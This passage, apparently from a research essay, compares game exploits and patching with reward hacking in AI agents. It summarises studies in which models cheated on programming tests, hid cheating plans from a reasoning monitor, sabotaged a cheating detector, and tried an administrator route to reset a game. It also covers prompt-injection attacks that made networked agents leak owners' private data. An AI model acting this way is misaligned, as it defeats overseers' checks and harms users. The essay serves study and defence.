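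In the simplest case, *γ* is 1. If the agent rides from 10 metres away to 5, it receives −5 − (−10) = 5 points. If it rides back out, it receives −10 − (−5) = −5 points. Any route that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra, because each value is added once and subtracted once. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form do not change which policies are best. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several agents, showing that such rewards leave the game's equilibria unchanged, though the agents may end up at a different one.

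This method can't fix a main reward that is wrong, such as the revenue target that led agents to arrange sham sales in the simulated coffee trade. The designer then has to replace the target.

#### Penalties and concealment

A penalty works if *qF* > *g*, where *q* is the chance of detection. But training rewards an agent for avoiding the penalty, whether it gives up the exploit or becomes harder to detect, which lowers *q*.

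Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a language model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for instance by making a program quit before the tests ran. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers used these flags to lower the reward, the first model learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning but often still cheated. The penalty had weakened the researchers' best way of detecting cheating. If they had repaired the tests so that quitting early counted as a failure, the model would have gained nothing by hiding that trick.

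#### Experiments that compare fixes

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared several restrictions on models doing programming tasks. The tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks because they could not check their work. Letting models read but not edit the tests preserved more of their normal performance, but they could still write programs that merely produced the answers the tests expected. Letting a model stop and report a problem also reduced cheating substantially in some models. This option resembles a change in incentives, because it gives a model that can't finish the task a better alternative to cheating.

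*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to limit the wider effects of reward hacking. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other settings. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a program meant to detect cheating.

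Preventing the model from cheating in the first place avoided this. Ordinary safety training afterwards only partly worked. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

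That last fix changes what the behaviour means to the model without removing it, much as a game developer might declare a known bug legal. It would not help a shared economy in which agents were copying money, because the copied money would keep entering the economy. It could help if researchers discovered an exploit late, lacked the resources to repeat the training and mainly worried about what else the agents had learned from the exploit.

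The results also suggest that researchers who fix a simulator should check whether the agents need retraining. An agent may have learned to look for faults in general, and fixing one fault does not remove that tendency. Restoring the agents from a checkpoint made before the exploit is usually safer than training them further, but it discards every useful skill they have learned since. If the rules are sound and the agents fail to defend against a strong strategy, researchers should leave the simulator unchanged and give the agents more practice against that strategy.

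All three studies of language models used one model at a time, mostly on programming tasks, so they provide little evidence about how other agents in a shared world would respond to a fix. To test that, researchers could save the world and all its agents, make five copies, apply a different one of the four fixes to each of four copies and leave the fifth unchanged. After the same amount of further play, they could compare how often agents in each copy still used the exploit, how well those agents did at honest tasks and how many different strategies remained in use. They would need to repeat each run several times, since two copies with the same fix can develop differently by chance.

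## What players and agents did after patches

Players usually use an exploit less after a patch, but that drop doesn't show what they did instead. Riot's rule against lane swaps stopped teams from swapping at the start of matches at First Stand, while New World players found other ways to copy gold after Amazon paused character transfers. A developer therefore has to keep watching the whole game after a patch, including the parts it didn't change.

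### Four outcomes

Sometimes a patch ends the behaviour. In a case that Dharna and colleagues collected, a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play the adventure game Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen looked different from every screen it had seen before. The agent stayed in the first town, because the moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden then raised the amount by which an image had to differ. Standing still no longer earned the reward, and exploring was the best way left to earn it, so the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

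Players may instead move to a substitute, another unintended strategy that serves the same purpose. In 2012, after CCP made their datacore loop unprofitable, the Goonswarm players in EVE Online inflated the price of an almost worthless item and earned loyalty points far more cheaply than before.

An exploit can also return in an altered form. The developer of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than the best humans, trained it against a known attack until it never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variant of the same attack.

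A patch can also create a new fault. Slashdot's *Ultima Online Patch Introduces Economy-Wrecking Bug?* (2003) summarises a post from PlayMoney, the blog of Julian Dibbell, a journalist trying to make a living by selling the game's goods. A patch meant to strengthen Ultima Online's economy had apparently also let some players make several hundred million gold in a week. According to hearsay from a players' forum, one player claimed more than 700 million on a single server, worth almost $10,000. The developer fixed the bug on 5 December. Dibbell thought the other new rules were working but feared that the price of a million gold would fall from $14 to $7.

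According to a reader's comment on the Slashdot page, players bought cloth from shopkeepers, cut it into bandages and sold the bandages back. If that is right, the patch created a profitable loop, and the developer could have found it by searching the new prices for loops before release.

These outcomes call for different responses. If an exploit comes back in an altered form, the patch probably covered too few cases. If players move to a substitute, the reward that attracted them is still there, and patching exploits one at a time may take years.

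### Measuring displacement

Suppose a strategy makes up 30% of play before a patch and 5% after it, while a substitute rises from 4% to 22%. The developer has left one server unpatched for comparison:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strategy, patched server | 30% | 5% | −25 points |
| Substitute, patched server | 4% | 22% | +18 points |
| Original strategy, unpatched server | 30% | 30% | 0 |
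| Substitute, unpatched server | 4% | 6% | +2 points |

The substitute would probably have gained 2 of its 18 points without the patch, so the patch accounts for 16. The original strategy lost 25 points, which makes the net displacement 16/25, or 64%. The other 9 points went to the rest of the game, possibly to honest play or to substitutes the developer has not noticed.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

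- Without the patch, both servers would have changed in the same way. If the substitute would have reached 10% on the patched server anyway, the patch accounts for only 12 points, and displacement is 48%.
- The patch affects only the patched server. Players who move to the other server to keep using the exploit spoil the comparison.
- Few players quit. In a game with 1,000 players, if 263 of the 300 exploiters leave, the original strategy falls to 5% and the substitute rises from 4% to 5.4% without gaining a single user.
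- The patch did not directly make the substitute stronger.
- The developer chose which substitute to measure before seeing the results. Some strategies grow by chance, so picking whichever grew most exaggerates displacement.

Shares of play also don't show whether the same people switched. Former exploiters might have gone back to honest play while newcomers took up the substitute. The developer can check this by following individual accounts.

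Harm also depends on how much a strategy earns, not just on its share of play. Suppose the original strategy earned 100 gold an hour and the substitute earns 20. The patch removed 25 × 100 = 2,500 units of unintended income, and displacement restored 16 × 20 = 320, or 13%. If the substitute earned 200 gold an hour, displacement would restore 128%, and the patch would have made the economy worse.

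Researchers who work with learning agents can meet most of these conditions by using copied worlds like those described earlier and leaving some copies unpatched. A game company can get a rougher comparison by releasing a patch in one region a few days early, but players elsewhere will read about it and may change their play before it reaches them.

### Studies of Dota 2 and League of Legends

Developers normally patch every server of a commercial game at about the same time, so most studies have no unpatched server for comparison. Researchers instead compare play before and after the patch, which makes it harder to separate the patch's effects from those of other events.

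*Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches* (Zhang and Keegan, 2022) analyzes 532 million matches of Dota 2 played within 30 days of 11 major patches between 2013 and 2016. Dota 2 is a team game much like League of Legends, but all its characters are free, so players can switch as soon as they read about a change. Zhang and Keegan compared the mix of characters that players picked each day with the mix 30 days after the patch. After four of the patches, the mix changed abruptly and then settled over the following weeks, as players tried new characters and gave some of them up.

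Players also concentrated more on a few characters the day after the patch than the day before in seven of the 11 cases. Zhang and Keegan measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if players pick every character equally often and approaches 1 as they concentrate on a few. After the largest patch, it rose from 0.393 to 0.440.

A survey of 449 players, most of them very experienced, helps explain why. After a patch, 44% pick the character they think is strongest, compared with 14% at other times. The share who pick a character to counter the other team falls from 34% to 19%. A developer who measured displacement in the first few days would probably overestimate it, because many players are only trying the substitute and few are trying to beat it.

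The coefficient rose from 0.274 before the first patch to 0.413 after the last. Play became more concentrated over those three years of patches, although it might have become even more so without them.

Zhang and Keegan conclude that bigger patches cause bigger changes in behaviour, but their evidence is weak. None of the four relationships they tested was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only 11 patches. Their data also contain sharp changes that no patch explains. Zhang and Keegan suspect that a server failure caused one and a major tournament caused another. A developer without an unpatched server to compare against could easily mistake such a change for displacement.

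Patches also affect characters that the developer did not change. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Burghardt and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 437,000 League of Legends matches across 62 patches. The champions Lucian and Vayne usually play the same position, and when one's win rate rose, the other's tended to fall (a correlation of −0.46). In one patch, Riot strengthened Vayne, and Lucian's win rate fell slightly.

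He and colleagues also used software to divide teams into groups that a patch had affected differently. For a large patch in late 2014, the software first split teams by whether they included Jinx, a champion that Riot had not changed. A developer who tracked only the patched champions would have missed this difference.

He and colleagues also state in their abstract that patches widen the gap between good and bad players, but the evidence for that narrowly missed statistical significance. Time since the last match was the only player characteristic with a significant effect, and players who had taken longer breaks gained more from patches. The researchers also warn that players are not randomly assigned to the matches before and after a patch. If good players switch to a champion that Riot has just strengthened, its win rate will rise by more than the patch alone would cause.

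A patch can even seem to have the opposite of its intended effect. Kica, La Manna and colleagues, in *Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs*, classified 7,710 changes from 164 League of Legends patches and compared them with results from 465,000 matches. The champion Kalista's win rate rose by 4.9 percentage points after a patch that weakened her in three ways. The same patch had strengthened several fighters who are good at killing marksmen, and Kalista escapes from them more easily than most marksmen do. Kica and colleagues suggest that this is why she gained on her rivals.

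Urgot's win rate fell by 29.5 points after a patch with eight improvements. His share of picks rose from 0.5% to 1%, probably because people who had never played this difficult champion wanted to try him. With so few matches, chance may also explain part of the fall.

### Trade limits in RuneScape and bans in EVE Online

The case of RuneScape, an online role-playing game, is closer to an experiment because its developer, the British studio Jagex, imposed a severe restriction and later removed it. Gold farmers were selling the game's coins for real money. They had to deliver the coins inside the game, in trades where the customer gave nothing of equal value in return. In December 2007, Jagex blocked unequal trades above a small limit.

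Jagex also closed the most obvious substitutes. It ended free fighting in the Wilderness, where farmers could deliver coins by letting customers kill them and take the money, and it limited the stakes in duels. These measures made coins much harder to sell but also stopped ordinary players from giving large gifts to friends, and many players protested.

Some players got around the limit by trading items that sold for much less than their official guide prices, which the game used to decide whether a trade was equal. For example, if an item had a guide price of 1 million coins but was worth only 600,000, a player could buy it from a friend for 1 million. The game counted the trade as equal, but the friend gained 400,000 coins. The players who inflated prices in EVE Online also exploited a gap between recorded and real prices.

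About nine out of ten votes in a Jagex poll favoured free trade, and the company lifted the restrictions in February 2011. Bots then became a much bigger problem. In October, Jagex released an anti-bot update and said it had banned 1.5 million accounts in a day. The restrictions had apparently suppressed the coin trade for three years without removing the demand for it. The increase in bots is imperfect evidence of this, though, because bot software may have improved in the meantime and some people ran bots only to advance their own characters.

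In June 2009, CCP banned about 6,200 EVE Online accounts that it had linked to currency farming, all during one maintenance period, in an operation called Unholy Rage. By CCP's figures, these accounts made up about 2% of active accounts but used about 30% of the servers' processing time. On average, each put about 21 times as much load on the servers as the average for other accounts: (30/2) ÷ (70/98) = 21.

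CCP could use processing time to check whether farmers had returned, without relying on its bot detectors. If the same number had come back with new accounts and the same methods, processing time should have risen again even if CCP failed to recognise them. But farmers still have their methods and customers after a ban, and CCP was still running campaigns against bots in 2011.

CCP had also given farmers' customers a legal substitute. From late 2008, players could buy game time from CCP with real money and sell it to other players for ISK. If a player switched from buying farmers' ISK to doing this, that was also displacement, but to a system CCP had designed.

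### Hide-and-seek and StarCraft

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment began with an unlimited play area, so the hiders could run away forever. They used their head start to pick up a wall and held it between themselves and the seekers as they fled. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders stopped running away endlessly after OpenAI enclosed the area with walls and added the penalty described earlier.

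In the enclosed space, the agents developed the kind of competition OpenAI had hoped for. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb over walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The seekers responded by climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and surfing it to the hiders' shelter. Without help from the researchers, the hiders eventually learned to counter this by locking the boxes before the seekers could move.

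The hiders also found a way to remove ramps. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at exactly the right angle, the simulator forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. It is unclear whether they discovered this before or after the seekers learned to surf. The exploit relied on the same walls that had stopped the endless flight, though in the original unlimited area the hiders could presumably have carried the ramps away.

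Box surfing is a poor example of displacement because it was the hiders who ran away and the seekers who surfed, so no agent moved from one exploit to the other. The walls stopped a strategy that always won, which gave both teams a reason to learn other strategies, including ones that used faults already in the simulator.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regain their shields over time, so the agents learned to wear the shields down, let them recover and attack again. If a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it at once earns the reward for 150 points of damage, but each full shield recovery lets the agents earn the reward for another 50.

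Agents also learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software could control them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took control of them and fought well enough to win. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over the units.

Dharna and colleagues report that the agents left the area after the designers had patched shield farming. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, told them that agents left the area in "the first experiments". Those experiments had no intermediate rewards for damage, so the agents had nothing to gain from farming shields. The two exploits probably came from different set-ups, which makes them weak evidence that patching one led agents to the other.

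### Go programs after retraining

Go provides better evidence because researchers have repeatedly attacked the same program, KataGo, after attempts to repair it. They train exploiter agents against a frozen copy of the program. One early agent tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the agent was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers fixed this by hand, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Further training then produced a different attack, the cyclic attack, which won 97% of games.

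In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and they can easily learn to defend against the attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that occur in the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the resulting versions and against two other kinds of defended program. One had been through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer,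 which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

The results depend on the number of visits, which is how many positions the defender examines before each move. With as few as 64 visits, KataGo plays better than humans.

| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
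| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks are variants of the original. The rings differ in size and position, and the attacker's stones inside them have different shapes, but a human defends against all of them in much the same way. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the danger but not the general pattern.

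The gift attack replaces the cyclic attack with a different exploit. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo thought it had killed survives. Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. But the separate attacker in the table started from the same early version and still ended up with a cyclic attack.

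The gift attacker needed 6% of the computing power used to train its opponent, and the separate attacker needed less than 5%. Defending against an attack that has already been found also takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining the usual network design with transformers reduced the known cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026. These designs still need tests against attackers trained specifically to beat them, because the programs that Tseng and colleagues defended also did well against known attackers and then lost to new ones.

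### Whether repeated patching converges

Repeated patching converges if each round leaves fewer or less harmful exploits, until little is left to find. Developers can often eliminate a particular fault, but the evidence so far does not show that patching converges for whole games.

A live game may never run out of exploits, because fixes and new content can both add faults. In a simple model, the developer fixes half of the game's faults each month, one fix in five creates a new fault, and new content adds 10 more. If there are *N* faults at the start of a month, fixes remove 0.5*N* and create 0.1*N*, so the total falls by 0.4*N* and rises by 10. It levels off at 25, where the two changes cancel out. Without new content, the total would fall by 40% a month, but it would never fall if each fix created one new fault on average.

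League of Legends seems to have settled into this kind of steady state. *On the Impact of Software Patching on Gameplay* (Claypool, Kica and colleagues, 2017) calculates that Riot made an average of about two gameplay changes a day, ten times its rate of bug fixes. Kica and colleagues found that the rate of gameplay changes stayed fairly steady as the game matured. Most champions' win rates were between 45% and 55%, with fewer extreme values than in a normal distribution, and Riot made the most changes to champions whose win rates were far from 50%. The patches may well have kept the game balanced, but only because Riot kept making them. Riot also changes the game to keep it interesting, so the number of changes overstates the number of faults.

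In Ultima Online, some corrections for inflation could make it worse. Koster explains that the game's data contained fixed amounts of gold for many things, such as the reward for killing a monster or the price of a castle. When gold lost value, players felt that the rewards were too small. Raising them brought more gold into the game, which reduced its value further. In December 2003, a dollar bought about 71,000 coins (at $14 per million), compared with 200 in the game's early years.

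The rules of Go did not change between rounds, so new content cannot explain the results there. Nine rounds of training helped in some ways. The separate attacker won only 4% of games against a defender using 4,096 visits, and more training no longer improved it, whereas the original attacker had quickly become effective against an undefended KataGo at that level. But the ninth attacker, which had more training than the earlier ones, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

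In the same experiment, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly, so researchers who stopped there might have concluded that the program was now secure. But the ninth attacker beat the versions of the program from all three rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

To show convergence, researchers would need to train several new attackers after each round with the same search effort, start them from different points, and keep them out of the defender's training. After round nine, about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor was enough to train an attacker that won more than 60% of games against a defender using 256 visits. If the same effort after 20 rounds produced only attackers that won a few percent of games, even with better attack methods, that would be good evidence that the defences were improving in general.

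Game developers cannot hold players' effort constant, but they can adjust for it by counting serious exploits per million hours of play. They could also measure net displacement after each patch. They should count exploits in old rules separately from those in new content, because the older parts of a game can be getting safer even if the total never falls. A drop in player reports would not be enough to show that a game is safer, since exploiters may keep quiet, as they did about EVE's starbases. Developers could test whether exploiters are keeping quiet by running the same agents on every version and offering a steady reward for reports.

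## Where the comparison between players and learning agents holds and fails

The horseshoe loop described earlier pays 4 coins a lap whether a person or a program uses it. Lessons about finding and closing such loops therefore carry over easily to learning agents, but those about how players respond to rules, penalties and one another carry over less well.

### Motive

Players want fun, status and fairness as well as gold, and many won't use an exploit even when they would gain from it. New World players reported the furniture exploit to Amazon, and many Diablo III players asked for a rollback that would have erased their own progress.

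Dharna and colleagues point out that people may respect unstated limits out of common sense, while an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented". One of their examples is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent only to maximise its score, and it found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. People could have found the lagoon too, but most play a racing game because they want to race.

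Because agents have narrower motives than players, the evidence from games about deterrence applies less well to them. A banned player can lose friends and a character built up over years, but a penalty influences an agent only if it affects the agent's reward or memory. This strengthens the case for fixing the rules themselves. A narrow motive also makes agents easier to predict in one respect. Researchers know the reward and can search for ways to raise it, whereas Ultima Online's designers had no way to guess that somebody would want 10,000 shirts.

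Agents built on language models seem to fall between these extremes, because they learned from human writing and people can give them rules in words. In the Minecraft experiment, Faldor and colleagues told the agents to pursue the goal without exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation. A fifth agent watched for such cheating and reported none. The other agents did take one shortcut. They deliberately jumped into the void to die and return to their beds, which let them leave the dragon's world and reset the dragon when it got stuck. Human players do the same, and the instructions allowed anything within the rules of survival mode. But this was a single run with cheat commands disabled, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done without the instruction.

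Further training can weaken this restraint. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. Every agent received rules of conduct and could report others for breaking them. In one version, the researchers had trained half the agents on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. These agents broke the rules more often in all three simulations.

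In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed false reports against competitors without being taught to. A single report removed its target, so good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, where one agent's overfishing harms the rest, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score, with growing penalties for repeated false reports. Their best system removed good agents at half the original rate while catching the same share of bad ones. Game developers could use the same idea, since many reports from players are also wrong.

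Even without harmful training, the same model can behave very differently from one game to another. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in one of the games Shi and colleagues tested and broke 61.9% of them in another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats. When told to be very bold and vengeful, almost all the agents cheated in two of ten runs, and they punished anyone who punished cheating. The paper concludes that such experiments show that language models can sustain norms, but not what the models themselves care about. Written rules are easy to add and worth trying, but an environment should not depend on agents obeying them.

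### Speed and sameness

Agents can try more things than people, but copies of one model may share a weakness. Suppose each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of falling for a trick. On average, 10 will, and the chance that nobody does is only about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a weakness that makes all 1,000 of its copies fall for the trick, and otherwise they all resist. The average is still 10 victims, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Real copies are somewhere between these two cases because they have different instructions and memories and make some random choices.

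Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market for AI customers and businesses, came close to the second case. The researchers tried prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Under strong attacks, customer agents running GPT-4o sent all their payments to the manipulative business, according to InfoQ (2025). An advertisement is very unlikely to win every customer in a human market.

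Testing one agent is therefore more informative when the others are copies of it, but a weakness that the test misses is also more dangerous because every copy shares it. Mixing models could limit the damage, though Shi and colleagues found that some models did persistently worse than others in mixed groups. Researchers should test the mix they intend to use.

#### Unusual strategies

Most tricks recorded in games are ones that people thought of, and agents may fall for others. Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for such tricks (*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, 2026). When they asked a language model for negotiating tactics, it suggested familiar ones, such as starting with an extreme offer. They then gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to negotiation, and had it turn each into about 12 tactics, about 30,000 in all. One tactic, based on an article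 about neural networks, has the buyer claim that its payment software is mathematically unable to pay more than $3.

The researchers tried the tactics in a simple market. A seller had 10 coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, so it made a loss if it accepted less than that. The buyer, GPT-5.1, had $30 and valued the beans at $8 each. The two had five turns to agree on a price.

| Seller | Share of negotiations in which the seller made a loss |
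|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

When GPT-5.1 played both sides without special tactics, neither side made a loss in 1,000 negotiations. That result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3%, so the increase to 0.5% is modest. Huang and colleagues give no loss rate for ordinary hard bargaining, so it is difficult to say how much the strange stories contributed.

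Still, a success rate of 0.5% can matter when attempts take little effort. An attacker who tries 200 of these tactics has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>), and can then reuse any successful tactic against other copies of the model.

Newer models also bargain badly against honest opponents. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, and they usually accepted a price close to the most their users would pay. Telling them to work harder for the user helped only a little. A search that starts from a list of famous game exploits would probably miss weaknesses like these.

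#### How quickly agents adapt

Trying many strategies is different from adapting to an opponent. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models took longer than people to detect and respond to a change in their opponent's strategy partway through a series of repeated games. But agents can also adapt quickly. In the restaurant game that Shi and colleagues used, five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke all their promises in the first round but only 6% in the second.

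A developer who leaves a strong strategy alone is relying on players to find a counter. This is riskier when the players are copies of one agent, because they may all fail to find a counter that human amateurs can learn. The Go program KataGo, for example, failed to find the cyclic attack.

### What tests of single agents missed

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, all of which OpenAI has since surpassed. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, transfer money and trade, and they had weeks of shared history before the tests. They also voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

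In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message that described a game. It told the agent to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent and forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test, and each disclosed data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. The platform required 30 minutes between posts, but this evidently did not apply to private messages.

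The second attack spread a false accusation. The attacker persuaded one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some of the agents invented evidence. Another agent called the discussion a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

For the third attack, the researchers created three accounts with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many agents checked with those accounts and then revealed details of private conversations. Some refused, and one remarked that agreement among several accounts doesn't prove they have authority.

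In the fourth attack, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions. Over five messages, it obtained the medical schedule and emergency contact of the second agent's owner and passed them to the attacker, who never contacted the second agent.

Microsoft Research's claim that no test of an isolated agent could reproduce these attacks is only partly true. A tester posing as another agent could have found that an agent would hand over wallet data when asked. But the tester would not have seen the message circulate, invented evidence attract more comments, or the attacker's identity disappear after one step.

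These results strengthen the lesson from gold-farming groups and colluding teams that developers need to examine connections between accounts. Microsoft Research recommends tracing messages across the network, limiting how many times agents can forward them, and checking whether accounts that support the same claim are independent. The last check resembles a game company's search for one person with several accounts.

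Some agents developed a defence without being told to. One wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Human players warn one another about scams similarly. But the researchers had no comparison group without the manifesto, so they could not tell how much it helped.

### Control

Researchers could answer this kind of question with an experiment, because they can reset agents to an earlier state, which a game company can't do with its players. They could restore 40 copies of the platform from just before the manifesto, block the post in half of them and repeat the attacks in all 40. If 60% of agents complied without the manifesto and 30% with it, the manifesto probably helped.

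This strengthens the lessons about rollbacks and measuring displacement, since researchers can do both properly, while game companies can only approximate them. Repeating a run may also be affordable. The Minecraft run cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price, so 20 runs would cost about $10,400. Faldor and colleagues recorded every program and message and saved the world every five minutes, so other researchers could also start from a chosen point in a run.

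Records of actions alone can mislead. *M3-BENCH* (2026) warns that an agent may cooperate for many rounds to build trust, then betray its partner at a critical moment. An agent that betrays its partner in only one of 20 rounds still has a cooperation rate of 95%. Its messages and written reasoning might reveal the plan earlier, though OpenAI's experiment with penalties showed that training can teach a model to leave such plans out.

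Researchers lose some of this control when they use a commercial model, because they can clear an agent's memory but usually can't restore or retrain the model's weights. They lose more when agents deal with real people. Some agents on Microsoft's platform forwarded false security alerts to their owners, who would still remember the alerts after the platform was restored. Google DeepMind's offline copy of EVE Online avoids this problem, which would arise on a live server.

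### The edge of the environment

An agent that can write programs may also act on the software around its environment. Human players do this too, as when Habitat players altered their copies of the game. But many agents need programming tools for their ordinary work, so inspecting the surrounding software takes them little extra effort. In the Minecraft run, agents read details of the dragon's internal state that a person playing normally does not see, such as the number of its current behaviour phase. The researchers had given them the library for doing this, and nothing suggests that the agents broke a rule.

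A similar habit spoiled some results in *CausalGame* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out a game's hidden causes by experimenting. Some agents' reports showed a suspicious amount of knowledge, which the researchers traced to a leak in their own software. The scenario's name contained the words "trap" and "env_shift", and one agent concluded from this that conditions would change between the two stages. Access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and from 66% to 94% for the model GLM-5.1. After failing the second stage, some agents also tried to reset the game through a route meant for administrators.

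Even in hardware, an optimization process can exploit something outside the intended setup. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver, which scored almost perfectly by picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

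This difference extends the lesson that a game's server should not trust what a player's computer reports. Before a run, researchers should list everything an agent can read or change, including file names, error messages, logs, shared storage and administrator controls. The StarCraft agents that gained by leaving the researchers' area of control and the OpenAI agents that built a message board both used parts of the system that a review of the task alone would probably have missed.

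Researchers could also plant a false clue, such as a scenario name that describes the wrong trap. If an agent prepares for that trap when nothing in its experiments suggested it, the agent is probably relying on the name. That preparation would be stronger evidence than finding the name in the agent's report, since an agent might repeat a name without using it.

### Bias in the record

The public record of game exploits is a poor guide to how often exploits spread or fixes fail. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 faults, fixes 900 before they do any harm and lets 100 spread. If 2% of the harmless faults and 50% of the harmful ones are reported publicly, the record contains 18 faults that were fixed in time and 50 that spread. A reader would conclude that 74% of faults spread, when the true figure is 10%.

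Developers also choose what to publish. CCP published its long starbase report after the exploit had become public, and Blizzard and Amazon had reason to emphasise how much copied gold they had recovered. Players may exaggerate their profits, or hide them to avoid punishment. Patch notes are probably less selective than accounts of famous exploits. The League of Legends patch notes that Kica and colleagues studied include many changes that nobody would write an article about, but developers can also fix faults without listing them.

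The AI record has the same problem. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases and mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so their collection shows what agents can do but not how often they do it. Tests by people trying to cause failures don't show how often agents normally fail either. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents. Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents fell for the false audit, but not how many were approached.

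Retelling can make a case sound worse. Less than a week after the original report, Huang and colleagues wrote that single malicious messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The original report says the message reached six agents on a platform of more than 100.

A single well-documented case still proves that a fault is possible, and a developer can check for it without knowing how common it is. To estimate how often exploits spread or patches fail, researchers would need to record every fault they find, including those they fix before any agent uses them. They could publish the full list, or a random sample if some entries are too sensitive.

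### How far games can serve as a guide

Games may well teach the wrong lessons. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses poker to show how complicated it is to model other players, but says the general problem is much broader than such a "rigidly structured game" can illustrate. Schroeder de Witt similarly points out that modern agents often communicate in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions, which gives them more ways to cooperate and to deceive.

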